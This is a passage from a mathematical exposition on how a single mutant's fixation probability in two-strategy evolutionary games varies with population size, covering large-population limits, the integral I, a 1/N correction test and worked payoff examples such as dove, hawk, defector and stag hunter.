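D_3 = 1 + γ_1(3)[1 + γ_2(3)] > 1 + 2γ_1(3) = 1 + (c + d)/b > 1 + c/b = D_2

ρ_3 is always below ρ_2 in these games. For larger populations, the claim that their curves never rise is based on Pires and Broom's numerical search. The claim is probably true, but a reader who needs certainty about a particular cooperator would need at least to compute the curve over the population sizes that matter.

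The third ordering without a complete proof, d > b > c > a, is much closer to one than the other two. The games still unproved have bc > ad and c + d < 2b. For these, the ratio comparison in Theorem 2 still works at every population size, and the requirement γ_1(N+1) ≥ 1 fails only when N is below (d − c)/(d − b). Pires and Broom note that the whole ordering is therefore covered for large N. For any given game, this leaves a finite number of steps to check by computer.

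Take [1, 10, 2, 11]. Here bc = 20 exceeds ad = 11, and c + d = 13 is less than 2b = 20, so neither theorem covers the game. But (d − c)/(d − b) = 9, which means that every step from N = 9 onwards is a fall. The formula supplies the rest:

| N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_N | 0.833 | 0.530 | 0.376 | 0.284 | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Seven comparisons complete the proof for this game.

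Another theorem about the same ordering is easy to mistake for the missing proof. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if its user never earns less than the opponent in a single encounter. In a two-strategy game, the mutant's strategy has this property when b ≥ c. An insuperable strategy can still be dominated, and with strict inequalities the mutant's strategy is both exactly when d > b > c > a. Chalub and Souza proved that such a mutant's fixation probability is above the neutral benchmark 1/N in populations smaller than both (d − a)/(d − b) and (d − a)/(c − a), and below it in populations larger than both.

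In the game [1, 10, 2, 11], the two critical sizes are both 10. At N = 10 every fitness ratio equals 1, so ρ_N is exactly 0.1. Selection favors the mutant in smaller populations and opposes it in larger ones. This shows whether ρ_N is above or below 1/N, but it doesn't prove that ρ_N always falls, because even though 1/N falls as N grows, ρ_N could rise for a few steps without crossing it.

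## Finding the limit in very large populations

The last letter of a shape code, P or 0, depends on the value that ρ_N approaches as N grows without bound, with the payoffs and w fixed. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations*, worked out this large-population limit for every class of game by approximating sums with integrals. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, proved the limits rigorously and corrected one of them. At w = 1 their theorem amounts to a short procedure:

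1. If b ≤ d, the limit is 0.
2. If b > d and a ≥ c, the limit is 1 − d/b.
3. If b > d and a < c, which makes it an anti-coordination game, compute the integral I defined below. The limit is 1 − d/b if I is negative and 0 if I is positive. If I is exactly zero, the limit lies between these two values.

When w is below 1, the same procedure applies to the transformed payoffs.

### The first terms of the sum

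The limit of ρ_N follows from the limit of its denominator, the sum of products of fitness ratios. While mutants are a tiny fraction of the population, almost every encounter is with a resident. A mutant then earns about b and a resident about d, so the ratios are close to d/b. For the dove among hawks, d/b is 0.6, and in a population of 1,000 the first ratio is 0.6006 and the tenth is 0.6055. The sum therefore starts out like a geometric series:

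1 + d/b + (d/b)² + (d/b)³ + …

If b > d, this series adds up to b/(b − d), and the reciprocal is 1 − d/b. If b < d, the terms grow. If b = d, the early terms are all close to 1, and their number increases with N. So when b ≤ d, the early terms alone make the denominator grow without bound, and ρ_N tends to zero regardless of the later terms.

To make this exact, Sample and Allen split the sum at k = ln N. Since ln N grows without bound, the first part eventually includes any given term of the geometric series. But ln N / N tends to zero, so mutants remain a vanishing fraction of the population throughout this part, and all its ratios tend to d/b.

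When b > d, the limit depends on whether the terms after the cut at k = ln N add anything. If the mutant plays a dominant strategy, all the ratios are below 1 in a large population, even when mutants are common, so the products keep shrinking at least as fast as a geometric series. The sum of the terms after the cut therefore tends to zero, and the limit is 1 − d/b. For the Prisoner's Dilemma defector [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1], the limit is 1 − 2.1/4 = 0.475.

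### Why a dominant strategy can still fail

The defector is fitter than the cooperators at every stage, yet in a very large population it fails more than half the time, which Antal and Scheuring called particularly surprising. As with constant fitness, a lineage is most at risk while it is small. While mutants are rare, each change in their number is an increase with probability b/(b + d) and a decrease with probability d/(b + d). For the defector these probabilities are 0.656 and 0.344, so the first change wipes out the lineage about a third of the time. If the lineage grows to two, it can still fall back to one and then to none.

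Antal and Scheuring also show that a small number m of mutants takes over with probability 1 − (d/b)^m. This probability is 0.475 for a single defector, 0.960 for five and 0.998 for ten. Almost all failures therefore happen while there are only a few mutants and encounters with them are too rare for a and c to matter, which is why neither payoff appears in the limit.

If b is only slightly larger than d, the limit is close to zero. In Taylor and colleagues' game [3.1, 1.02, 3, 1], where the mutant plays the dominant strategy, the limit is 1 − 1/1.02, or about 0.02.

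### The integral I

In an anti-coordination game, the later ratios are above 1, as in the dove's case, so the products shrink at first and then grow. The question is whether they grow enough to matter. When the population is very large, the fitness ratio depends only on the fraction x of mutants:

γ(x) = [cx + d(1 − x)] / [ax + b(1 − x)]

The logarithm of a product of ratios is the sum of their logarithms. Over the whole range from one mutant to N − 1, this sum is roughly N times the average of ln γ(x), which is the integral

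I = ∫ ln γ(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1

The last term of the denominator, the product of all the ratios, is therefore roughly e^(NI). The integral has a closed form:

I = (c ln c − d ln d)/(c − d) − (a ln a − b ln b)/(a − b)

If c = d, 1 + ln c replaces the first fraction, and if a = b, 1 + ln a replaces the second. The first fraction is 1 plus the average logarithm of the residents' payoff over all mutant frequencies, and the second is 1 plus the same average for mutants. The 1s cancel, so I is negative when the average logarithm of payoff is higher for mutants than for residents.

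Suppose I is negative. Since ln γ(x) rises with x in an anti-coordination game, its average from 0 to any x is at most I. Sample and Allen use this to show that the product of the first k ratios is at most a constant times e^(kI). These bounds again form a shrinking geometric series, so the sum of the terms after k = ln N tends to zero and the limit is 1 − d/b. If I is positive, the products exceed 1 from some mutant fraction below 100% and grow exponentially from there, so the denominator grows without bound and ρ_N tends to zero.

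For the dove, with payoffs [5.5, 5, 6, 3], the calculation is

(6 ln 6 − 3 ln 3)/3 = 2.485

(5.5 ln 5.5 − 5 ln 5)/0.5 = 2.658

I = 2.485 − 2.658 = −0.173

The integral is negative, so the limit is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Exchanging the roles of mutant and resident reverses the sign of I. In an anti-coordination game where I is not zero, the fixation probability of a single mutant therefore has a positive limit for exactly one of the two strategies. For a hawk among doves in the game [3, 6, 5, 5.5], I is 0.173 and the limit is zero, even though a lone hawk earns 6 while the doves earn about 5.5. In a population of 50, a single hawk takes over with probability 0.0001, compared with 0.366 for a single dove among hawks.

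Souza and colleagues remark that this result seems paradoxical. An infinite population would settle at 80% doves and stay there. They prove that in a finite population, the probability that doves eventually take over tends to 1 as the population grows, from any fixed starting mixture, whether it contains 90% doves or 10%. A lone hawk's lineage may well survive its risky early phase and spread, but it almost always dies out eventually, though this can take an extremely long time.

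The strategy with the larger share of the stable mixture does not always win, although the dove does. *Fixation in large populations* (Chalub and Souza, 2014) showed that a type can make up nearly all of the stable mixture and still be almost certain to die out. A milder example is the game [0.1, 10, 1.1, 8]. Its stable mixture is two-thirds mutants, but I is 0.047, so the mutant's limiting fixation probability is zero. A rare mutant is only 1.25 times as fit as the residents, whereas a rare resident is 11 times as fit as the mutants. Comparing ordinary averages would also wrongly favor the mutant, because a + b is 10.1 and c + d is only 9.1. The logarithm gives much more weight to the mutant's very low payoff of 0.1.

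The payoff ordering determines the sign of I in two of the six anti-coordination orderings. When b > c > a > d, I is always negative because the mutant's higher payoff exceeds the resident's higher payoff and its lower payoff exceeds the resident's lower one. When c > b > d > a, both inequalities are reversed and I is always positive. This is why Pires and Broom found only positive limits in the first ordering and only zero limits in the second. In the other four orderings, I can have either sign.

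### How quickly the probability falls to zero

Two mutants with a limit of zero can have very different prospects in a population of 100, so the rate of decline matters too. If the mutant plays a dominated strategy, the ratios are above 1 in a large population and the last terms of the denominator are the largest. Counting back from the end, each term is about a/c times the one after it, so together they add up to about c/(c − a) times the final term. Antal and Scheuring put e^((N−1)I) for the final term and obtained

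ρ_N ≈ (1 − a/c) e^(−(N−1)I)

Replacing the sum of logarithms with an integral gives the right exponential rate but the wrong constant in front. It introduces an error of order 1/N for each of the N − 1 ratios, so the total error approaches a fixed value rather than zero as N grows. Souza and colleagues call this the continuation error. Part of it comes from treating separate steps as a continuous curve, and the rest comes from ignoring that individuals do not play against themselves.

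Sample and Allen calculated both parts for the case I = 0. The same steps work for other values of I and show that the product of all the ratios is close to √(ac/(bd)) e^((N−1)I). The corrected formula is therefore

ρ_N ≈ (1 − a/c) √(bd/(ac)) e^(−(N−1)I)

The corrected formula also applies to anti-coordination games with a positive I. For a cooperator among defectors with payoffs [2.1, 1.9, 4, 2], I is 0.387, so in large populations each extra resident divides the fixation probability by about 1.47. At N = 10 the exact value is 0.0093. The corrected formula gives 0.0098, and the version without the square root gives 0.0146.

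In a coordination game, the ratios start above 1 and fall below 1 when the mutants pass the threshold fraction x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). The terms of the denominator therefore rise and then fall, forming a hump around k = x*N. The height of the hump grows exponentially with N and its width grows like √N, which gives

ρ_N ≈ C e^(−NH) / √N

Here H is the integral of ln γ(x) from 0 to x*. Souza and colleagues derived the constant C with the continuation error included. To calculate H and C at w = 1 when the payoffs are distinct, write s = a − b − c + d and m = (ad − bc)/s, which is the payoff that both strategies earn at the threshold. Then

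H = (m ln m − d ln d)/(c − d) − (m ln m − b ln b)/(a − b)

C = √(sd/(2πbm)) × (m/d)^(d/(c−d)) × (b/m)^(a/(a−b))

This constant corrects a sign in the formula that Souza and colleagues print for ρ_N. The line before it in their proof has the right sign. The stag hunter [50, 1, 18, 2] shows how much the constant matters. Here m = 2.485, H = 0.0086 and C = 0.835. At N = 100, the fixation probability is:

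| Calculation | ρ_100 for the stag hunter |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.031 |
| Formula above | 0.035 |
| Without the continuation error | 0.062 |
| With the misprinted sign | 0.215 |

In a coordination game, the fixation probability of a single mutant playing either strategy tends to zero as the population grows, but the rates can be very different. For example, in a stag hunt where selection favours stag hunters once they reach 3% of the population, each extra resident in a very large population lowers a single stag hunter's fixation probability by only about 0.9%. Hare hunters have to reach 97% before selection favours them, so each extra resident lowers a single hare hunter's fixation probability by about 57%.

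Physicists had already calculated the exponential decline in coordination games by a different method. *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (2009) used the WKB method, which comes from quantum physics and approximates quantities that change exponentially. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, also included the factor in front of the exponential. According to the 2009 paper, the common diffusion approximation, which treats the number of mutants as a continuous quantity with random noise, has exponentially large errors once the selection strength exceeds about 1/√N. It is therefore unsuitable for large populations at w = 1.

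### When I is exactly zero

At I = 0, the last terms of the denominator neither vanish nor grow without bound, so both ends of the sum contribute to the limit. Antal and Scheuring assumed that the two ends contribute equally. This assumption doubles the denominator and halves the fixation probability from 1 − d/b to (1 − d/b)/2.

Sample and Allen calculated the two contributions separately. The first terms add up to b/(b − d), as before. The last terms add up to c/(c − a) times the product of all the ratios, which they found in two steps:

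- By the trapezoidal rule, the sum of ln γ(k/N) over all k from 1 to N − 1 tends to ½ ln(ab/(cd)) when I = 0.
- The rule against playing oneself changes each ratio slightly, and these changes add ln(c/b) to the sum.

Together these make ½ ln(ac/(bd)), so the product tends to √(ac/(bd)) and not to 1. Adding the contributions from both ends and taking the reciprocal gives the limit:

(b − d)(c − a) / [b(c − a) + c(b − d)√(ac/(bd))]

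Raising d in the dove's game from 3 to about 4.53 brings I to zero. For [5.5, 5, 6, 4.53], the contributions are

first terms: 5/0.47 = 10.64

last terms: 6/0.5 × √(33/22.65) = 14.48

Their sum is 25.12, so the limit is 0.040. The older formula gives 0.047. Sample and Allen attribute the difference to using an integral instead of a sum, but this explains only part of it. Even if the product of all the ratios tended to 1, the last terms would add up to 12, not 10.64, and the limit would be 0.044.

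The older formula can also underestimate the limit. Sample and Allen's own counterexample is the game [e, 2e, 4, 4], where e is the base of natural logarithms and I is exactly zero. The correct limit is 0.167, but the older formula gives 0.132.

The limit changes abruptly where I equals zero, although few real games will have exactly that value. With the dove's other payoffs fixed, the limit is about 0.094 when d is just below the critical value, 0.040 at that value and 0 just above it. But ρ_N changes smoothly with d at any particular population size.

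### Ties between payoffs

The 24 payoff orderings leave out games in which a = c or b = d. In these games the two strategies do equally well against one of the two opponents, and Antal and Scheuring worked out what happens:

| Tie | Behaviour of ρ_N in large populations |
|---|---|
| a = c and b > d | tends to 1 − d/b |
| a = c and b < d | falls to zero exponentially, with an extra factor of 1/√N |
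| b = d and a > c | falls to zero like 1/√N |
| b = d and a < c | falls to zero exponentially |
| a = c and b = d | falls to zero like 1/N |

These results follow the text of their paper. Their summary table swaps the two cases with a = c and b ≠ d.

When b = d and a > c, a lone mutant has almost no advantage, but its lineage gains one as it grows. The first ratios are close to 1 and fall slowly, so about √N terms contribute to the denominator and ρ_N tends to zero. Sample and Allen proved that ρ_N nevertheless stays above 1/N, the fixation probability under neutral drift, in every sufficiently large population. In the game [2, 1, 1, 1] with N = 100, for example, the mutant takes over with probability 0.072, compared with 0.010 under neutral drift.

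With both ties, a = c and b = d, the two strategies earn the same against any given opponent. Antal and Scheuring treat this as neutral in large populations, and the decline does follow 1/N, but the constant can differ from 1. The residents' total payoff when there are k mutants equals the mutants' total when there are k + 1, so almost everything in the products cancels. The exact result is

ρ_N = 2b / [(a + b)N]

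For the game [1, 3, 1, 3], the fixation probability of a single mutant is 1.5/N, which is 1.5 times the neutral value of 1/N at every population size. The mutant's whole advantage comes from the rule that individuals don't play against themselves. Under this rule, a mutant has one more resident to play against than a resident does, and playing against a resident gives a higher payoff than playing against a mutant.

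## Testing whether the probability rises towards its limit

When ρ_N has a positive limit, in large populations it either falls towards that limit from above or rises towards it from below. The first correction to the limit, a term proportional to 1/N, shows which, and calculating it requires only the four payoffs.

### The first correction

Write q for d/b, so that the limit is 1 − q. A positive limit requires b > d, so q is below 1. The average payoffs from the Moran process can be rewritten as

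mutant: b + (a − b)(k − 1)/(N − 1)

resident: d + (c − d)k/(N − 1)

A mutant earns b from everyone except the k − 1 other mutants, and a resident earns d from everyone except the k mutants. Replacing N − 1 with N changes these payoffs only by terms of order 1/N², which do not matter here. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Divide the resident's payoff by the mutant's and keep terms up to 1/N. With u = (c − d)/d and v = (a − b)/b, this gives γ_k ≈ q[1 + (uk − v(k − 1))/N].
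2. Multiply the first j ratios. To this order the corrections simply add up, so the product is approximately q^j [1 + (u j(j + 1)/2 − v j(j − 1)/2)/N].
3. Sum the products over all j from 0 upwards. The sum of q^j is 1/(1 − q), the sum of q^j j(j + 1)/2 is q/(1 − q)³, and the sum of q^j j(j − 1)/2 is q²/(1 − q)³. The denominator of the fixation probability is therefore about 1/(1 − q) + (uq − vq²)/[(1 − q)³N].
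4. Take the reciprocal, again keeping terms up to 1/N.

The result is

ρ_N ≈ (1 − q) − Δ/N, with Δ = (uq − vq²)/(1 − q)

or, in terms of the payoffs,

Δ = [b²(c − d) − d²(a − b)] / [b²(b − d)]

The denominator of Δ is positive, so for large N the curve rises if b²(c − d) > d²(a − b) and falls if the inequality is reversed. When w is below 1, the condition applies to the transformed payoffs.

Step 3 keeps only the early terms of the sum. Sample and Allen split the sum at k = ln N, which is enough to find the limit but not a correction as small as 1/N. In an anti-coordination game, their bound on the later terms is a constant times e^(kI), which at k = ln N is a constant times N^I. For the dove among hawks, N^I is N^−0.17, much larger than 1/N. Splitting the sum at k = (ln N)² makes the bound small enough, because it then shrinks faster than any power of 1/N. Continuing the same expansion gives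 terms in 1/N² and higher powers of 1/N, so the change from ρ_N to ρ_{N+1} is close to Δ/N² and has the same sign as Δ once N is large enough.

For the dove [5.5, 5, 6, 3], Δ is 1.41. At N = 50 the approximation gives 0.372, compared with an exact value of 0.366. At N = 20 it gives 0.330, compared with 0.283. We can use the approximation to tell whether the probability rises or falls towards its limit for large N, but not to locate reliably the population size at which the curve turns.

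Under constant fitness, u, v and Δ are all zero, and the curve falls towards its limit exponentially. In any other game where Δ is zero, the next term decides. It is

−q²(1 + q)v² / [(1 − q)N²]

which is always negative, so the curve still ends by rising.

### What the condition compares

As the population grows, a small group of mutants makes up a smaller share of everyone's encounters. This dilution affects both types. If residents earn more from mutants than from one another (c > d), they lose some of that benefit, which helps the mutants. If mutants earn more from one another than from residents (a > b), they lose some of that benefit too, which hurts them. Dividing the condition by b² puts the two effects side by side:

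c − d > q²(a − b)

The effect on the mutants has less weight, by a factor of q². One factor of q arises because a lone mutant meets only residents, so a − b matters only once there are two mutants. The other arises because b is larger than d, so the same change in payoff is a smaller proportion of a mutant's fitness than of a resident's.

The differences c − d and a − b can both be negative. In the donation game with a defector as the mutant, both equal −B, where B is the benefit a cooperator provides. Since q² is below 1, −B is less than −q²B, so by Theorem 1 the curve eventually falls.

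### A test on published curves

Pires and Broom plotted the fixation probability for the games [a, 2, 1.8, 1] with a = 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The limit is 0.5 in every case, and the formula simplifies to Δ = 1.3 − a/4. The curve should therefore end by rising when a is below 5.2 and by falling when a is above 5.2. Their plots match this, with a DUP curve for a = 4, DUDP curves for a = 6, 8 and 10, and a UDP curve for a = 12. The formula also gives the right ending for their five standard examples with positive limits.

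They explain rises in large populations with a simpler rule, which is that the probability rises when mutants do relatively better among residents than among their own type (d/b < c/a). For this series, the rule puts the threshold at a = 3.6, so it wrongly predicts a fall for a = 4. It also fails for their UP example [10, 3, 2, 1], where the curve rises even though d/b is 1/3 and c/a is only 1/5.

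Writing Δ in another way shows what the rule leaves out:

Δ = (c/d − a/b) q/(1 − q) + (a/b − 1) q

The first term is positive exactly when d/b < c/a. The second term arises only because individuals do not play against themselves. If they did, only the first term would remain and the rule would be correct. When a is larger than b, each mutant misses an encounter that would have given it the higher payoff, a. This loss matters less as N grows, which helps the curve rise. At a = 4, the first term is −0.2 and the second is +0.5, so Δ is 0.3.

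The rule can also predict a rise when the probability falls. In every anti-coordination game with a positive limit, d/b is below 1 and c/a is above 1, so the rule predicts a rise. For some hawk mutants, however, the probability only falls as the population grows.

### Doves, hawks and defectors

The payoff ordering determines the signs of c − d and a − b, and for some orderings these signs are enough to tell whether the probability finally rises or falls towards its limit. The table lists every ordering that allows a positive limit, and its last column applies only to games whose limit is positive.

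| Payoff ordering | Type of mutant | End of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| c > a > b > d (dove) | anti-coordination game | rises |
| b > c > a > d, b > c > d > a, c > b > a > d | anti-coordination game | rises |
| b > d > c > a (hawk) | anti-coordination game | either |
| b > a > c > d | dominant strategy | rises |
| a > b > d > c | dominant strategy | falls |
| b > d > a > c (defector), b > a > d > c, a > b > c > d, a > c > b > d | dominant strategy | either |

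For the three orderings in the second row and for b > a > c > d, the condition holds because c − d is positive and a − b is negative. For the dove both are positive, but c is larger than a and d is smaller than b, so c − d is larger than a − b, and the factor q² makes the right-hand side smaller still. Pires and Broom tested these four anti-coordination orderings systematically and never found a curve that always falls to a positive limit, and the condition shows that no such curve exists.

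For hawks and defectors, both differences are negative, so the condition is easier to read as q²(b − a) > d − c. The payoff a mutant loses by meeting another mutant instead of a resident, multiplied by q², must exceed the payoff a resident loses by meeting a mutant instead of another resident. The Prisoner's Dilemma defector [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1] easily meets this condition. A defector earns 2 less against another defector than against a cooperator, while a cooperator earns only 0.2 less against a defector than against another cooperator. With q² = 0.276, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.2.

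The table below follows this defector, the dove and two hawks:

| N | Dove [5.5, 5, 6, 3] | Defector [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1] | Hawk [4.5, 10, 5, 7.5] | Hawk [1, 10, 2, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 0.467 | 0.345 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 0.235 | 0.446 | 0.251 | 0.513 |
| 20 | 0.283 | 0.462 | 0.228 | 0.507 |
| 50 | 0.366 | 0.471 | 0.242 | 0.503 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
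| Δ | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.15 |

The first three curves fall to a single minimum and then rise, which is the shape DUP. The defector's minimum is 0.445 at N = 9, the same population size as the dove's minimum, but its curve rises much less afterwards. The first hawk's curve reaches its minimum near N = 20. The second hawk's curve approaches its limit from above.

Pires and Broom write that nobody had previously reported a rise after a minimum for dominant strategies such as the defector. Broom and colleagues had already noticed the dove's rise. They also wrote that a mutant hawk's chance of taking over always falls as a well-mixed population grows, which is true of the two cases they plotted but not in general.

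In their version of Hawk-Dove, the resource is worth 5, every player has a background fitness of 5, and losing a fight between hawks reduces fitness by C. The mutant hawk's game is [(15 − C)/2, 10, 5, 7.5]. They plotted C = 2, where Δ is −0.21 and the curve falls to 0.25, and C = 13, where the limit is zero. The first hawk in the table above has C = 6, and its fixation probability rises from 0.228 to 0.25.

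For this family of games, Δ is positive when C is above about 3.9, and the hawk's limit is positive when C is below about 8.9. The hawk's curve therefore ends with a rise when C is between these values. Above 8.9, the dove has the positive limit, and its curve ends with a rise instead. This changeover happens where the integral I equals zero. Broom and colleagues put it too high, at C = 10, where the stable mixture is half hawks and half doves.

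### Endings that a scan can miss

For the ordering b > a > c > d, every curve must end by rising, but Pires and Broom's table of observed shapes includes the always-falling DP. One of the two must be wrong. The game [2, 2.1, 1.1, 1] has this ordering and is fairly close to constant fitness, since neither strategy's payoff depends much on the opponent. Here Δ is 0.11 and the exact values are:

| N | ρ_N |
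|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6563 |
| 3 | 0.5655 |
| 5 | 0.5168 |
| 7 | 0.5097 |
| 10 | 0.5115 |
| 20 | 0.5178 |
| 50 | 0.5215 |
| Limit | 0.5238 |

The curve reaches its minimum at N = 7 and then rises, as the condition requires, but the whole rise is less than 3% of the minimum. The rise would be easy to overlook on a plot that also shows the drop from 0.66.

In games even closer to constant fitness, the fixation probability starts to rise at a larger N and rises less. In the game [1.1, 1.101, 1.001, 1], ρ_N falls until about N = 86, then rises by only 0.0002 to its limit of 0.0917. A scan that stopped at N = 50, where Pires and Broom's plot of the positive-limit shapes ends, would show only the decline, and the game would be coded DP. Their DP entry for this ordering probably comes from a game of this kind. Removing that entry would not change their count of twelve orderings with rises, because they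 also found DUP and UP curves for this ordering.

In such games, the probability starts to rise only at larger population sizes because two opposing effects shrink at different rates. Each extra resident adds a term of roughly q^N to the denominator, so the downward effect shrinks exponentially. The upward effect of dilution is about Δ/N² per extra resident, which shrinks much more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two. This may happen only at a large population size if q is close to 1 or Δ is close to zero. Weakening selection brings q closer to 1, which moves the minimum to larger populations.

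Antal and Scheuring warned that how large a population must be for limiting results to apply depends on the payoffs. The same is true of how large it must be for the sign of Δ to be a reliable test. In anti-coordination games where I is only slightly below zero, for example, the last terms of the denominator shrink slowly as N grows, and the 1/N correction becomes accurate only once they are negligible.

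The sign of Δ provides a check on a finished scan. If the scan's last direction disagrees with it, the curve must turn at least once more beyond the largest computed population. If they agree, the curve may still turn again, but only an even number of times.

A scan that stops too early can also miss a final fall. The game [5.21, 2, 1.8, 1] is just above the threshold of 5.2 in Pires and Broom's series. Its fixation probability falls at first, then rises past 0.5 and peaks at around N = 1,500, less than a millionth above the limit. A scan up to N = 1,000 would show only a fall and then a rise, which gives the code DUP. But Δ is −0.0025, so the curve must end by falling, and the correct code is DUDP.

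## Finding rises in small and medium-sized populations

The sign of Δ shows whether a curve with a positive limit rises or falls as it approaches that limit, but many rises happen at much smaller N, and some happen in games whose limit is zero. For example, the stag hunter's fixation probability rises between N = 2 and N = 3, although it tends to zero in large populations. This first step is the easiest to analyse because it involves only three fitness ratios.

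### From two individuals to three

With one mutant and one resident, the only fitness ratio is γ_1 = c/b, so

ρ_2 = 1 / (1 + c/b) = b/(b + c)

With three individuals, the ratios are γ_1 = (c + d)/(2b) and γ_2 = 2c/(a + b), so

1/ρ_3 = 1 + (c + d)/(2b) × [1 + 2c/(a + b)]

The fixation probability rises if this is less than 1 + c/b. Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by 2b(a + b) gives

(c + d)(a + b + 2c) < 2c(a + b)

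which rearranges to

(a + b)(c − d) > 2c(c + d)

The right-hand side is positive, so c must be larger than d. Dividing by c − d then gives the third theorem of Pires and Broom:

Theorem 3. ρ_3 > ρ_2 exactly when c > d and a + b > 2c(c + d)/(c − d).

They state it as a sufficient condition, but the algebra also works in reverse, so no other game has a rise at this step.

The payoffs a and d have no effect at N = 2, but they affect the fixation probability from N = 3. With one mutant present, each resident now has half its encounters with the other resident, so if c is larger than d, its average payoff drops from c to (c + d)/2. This lowers γ_1, which still stays above half its earlier value because d is positive. The extra resident also changes the γ_1 term in the denominator to γ_1(1 + γ_2). The denominator can therefore shrink, raising the fixation probability, only if γ_2 is below 1, which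 means that each of two mutants must be fitter than the one remaining resident. A large a makes this easier because each mutant then has half its encounters with the other mutant.

The threshold 2c(c + d)/(c − d) is always more than 2c, so a or b must be larger than c. Since c is larger than d, this makes a or b the largest payoff of all, which leaves six orderings:

- a > b > c > d, a > c > b > d and b > a > c > d, where the mutant plays the dominant strategy;
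- b > c > a > d and b > c > d > a, which are anti-coordination games;
- a > c > d > b, the stag hunter's ordering.

Most games with these orderings still fail the test. For a given d, the threshold for a + b is lowest when c is about 2.4d, where it is about 11.7d. The probability can therefore rise at the first step only if a + b is more than about 11.7 times what residents earn from one another.

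### The best population size for a stag hunter

For the stag hunter in the game [50, 1, 18, 2], the threshold is 2 × 18 × 20/16 = 45, and a + b exceeds it at 51. The fixation probability rises until N = 15, where it reaches 0.0874, and then falls towards zero. Pires and Broom conclude that such games have an optimal population size for a single stag hunter. Here it is 15, even though the mutant's descendants then have 14 hare hunters to replace.

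The peak occurs because adding hare hunters helps the stag hunter only up to a limit, while also creating an obstacle that keeps growing. Each hare hunter meets the stag hunter less often, which lowers γ_1 from 18 at N = 2 to 3.1 at N = 15, but γ_1 can never fall below d/b = 2. Meanwhile, stag hunters need to be more numerous before selection favours them. Setting γ_k equal to 1 shows that their number must exceed (N + 48)/33. Two stag hunters are enough up to N = 17, three are needed from N = 18, and one more is needed for every further 33 individuals.

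The best population size would be different if we measured the stag hunter's advantage over a neutral mutant. Its fixation probability is 1.3 times 1/N at N = 15 and 3.0 times 1/N at N = 50, although the probability itself has fallen to 0.060 by then. Antal and Scheuring use this second measure when they discuss Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Among players who always defect, a single Tit-for-Tat player can be four or five times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant if the population is neither too small nor too large. This is a peak in N × ρ_N, which can occur even if ρ_N only falls as N grows.

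Pires and Broom also varied c, the payoff a hare hunter earns against a stag hunter, and plotted the games [50, 1, c, 2] for four values. The formula gives:

| N | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 35 | c = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0526 | 0.0385 | 0.0278 | 0.0217 |
| 3 | 0.0554 | 0.0361 | 0.0223 | 0.0152 |
| 5 | 0.0658 | 0.0377 | 0.0184 | 0.0097 |
| 10 | 0.0834 | 0.0458 | 0.0167 | 0.0054 |
| 20 | 0.0858 | 0.0497 | 0.0167 | 0.0029 |
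| 50 | 0.0598 | 0.0357 | 0.0118 | 0.0011 |
| Shape | UD0 | DUD0 | DUD0 | D0 |

By Theorem 3, the probability rises from N = 2 to N = 3 only if c is between about 2.4 and 21.1, which is true of only the first of these games. At c = 25 the probability falls at N = 3, then rises to a peak of 0.0499 at N = 18 before it falls for good. The reversal comes early because γ_1 keeps dropping steeply. At N = 3, γ_1 drops from 25 to 13.5, but the new term in the denominator is larger than this drop, so the denominator grows from 26 to 27.7. At N = 4, γ_1 drops to 9.7 and the denominator shrinks to 27.5, so the probability starts to rise.

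At c = 35 the rise has almost disappeared. The probability increases by less than 1% between N = 11 and N = 17, and it stays between 0.0167 and 0.0169 from N = 8 to N = 20. A simulation, or a scan that skips population sizes, would probably miss it. At c = 45 the probability only falls as N increases. A hare hunter then earns almost as much from meeting a stag hunter as another stag hunter would, so stag hunters need to make up a sixth of a large population before selection favours them.

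### After an initial rise

Three of the eight shapes start with a rise: UP, UDP and UD0. Which of them a game can have depends mainly on how its curve has to end.

The stag hunter's fixation probability has a limit of zero, so any initial rise must be followed by a fall. Pires and Broom found the shape UD0 only for stag hunters. In the three orderings where b is the largest payoff, every curve they found with an initial rise was UP. This agrees with the large-population condition, which implies that every curve in these orderings with a positive limit rises in large populations.

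One of these orderings, b > c > d > a, also includes games whose limit is zero, in which any initial rise would have to be followed by a fall. Pires and Broom report that systematic checks found no game in this ordering with both an initial rise and a zero limit, and a short proof shows that none exists. The proof shows that I is negative whenever there is an initial rise, which means that the average logarithm of payoff is higher for mutants than for residents.

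1. For a given sum a + b, the mutants' average is lowest when the two payoffs are furthest apart. Even then it is above ln(a + b) − 1.
2. With t = c/d, the residents' average is ln c + (ln t)/(t − 1) − 1. So I is negative whenever a + b is at least c × t^(1/(t−1)).
3. Theorem 3 requires a + b to be more than c × 2(t + 1)/(t − 1). It remains to show that 2(t + 1)/(t − 1) is larger than t^(1/(t−1)).
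4. If t is 2 or more, the first expression is above 2 and the second is at most 2. If t is between 1 and 2, the first is above 6 and the second is below e, or 2.72.

An anti-coordination game whose fixation probability rises from N = 2 to N = 3 therefore always has a positive limit.

In the two remaining orderings, a > b > c > d and a > c > b > d, the mutant plays the dominant strategy and the curve can end either way. Both its start and its end depend on a, the payoff mutants earn from one another. Theorem 3 and the condition for large populations become two thresholds:

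the first step is a rise if a > 2c(c + d)/(c − d) − b

the curve ends by falling if a > b + (b/d)²(c − d)

A large a helps the mutants at N = 3 because it is then that they first meet each other. In a large population, dilution gives it the opposite effect on the trend. Together, the two directions nearly determine the shape, and they give the right result for all five of Pires and Broom's standard examples with positive limits:

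| First step | End of the curve | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | DUP | [3, 4, 2, 1] |
| rises | rises | UP | [10, 3, 2, 1] |
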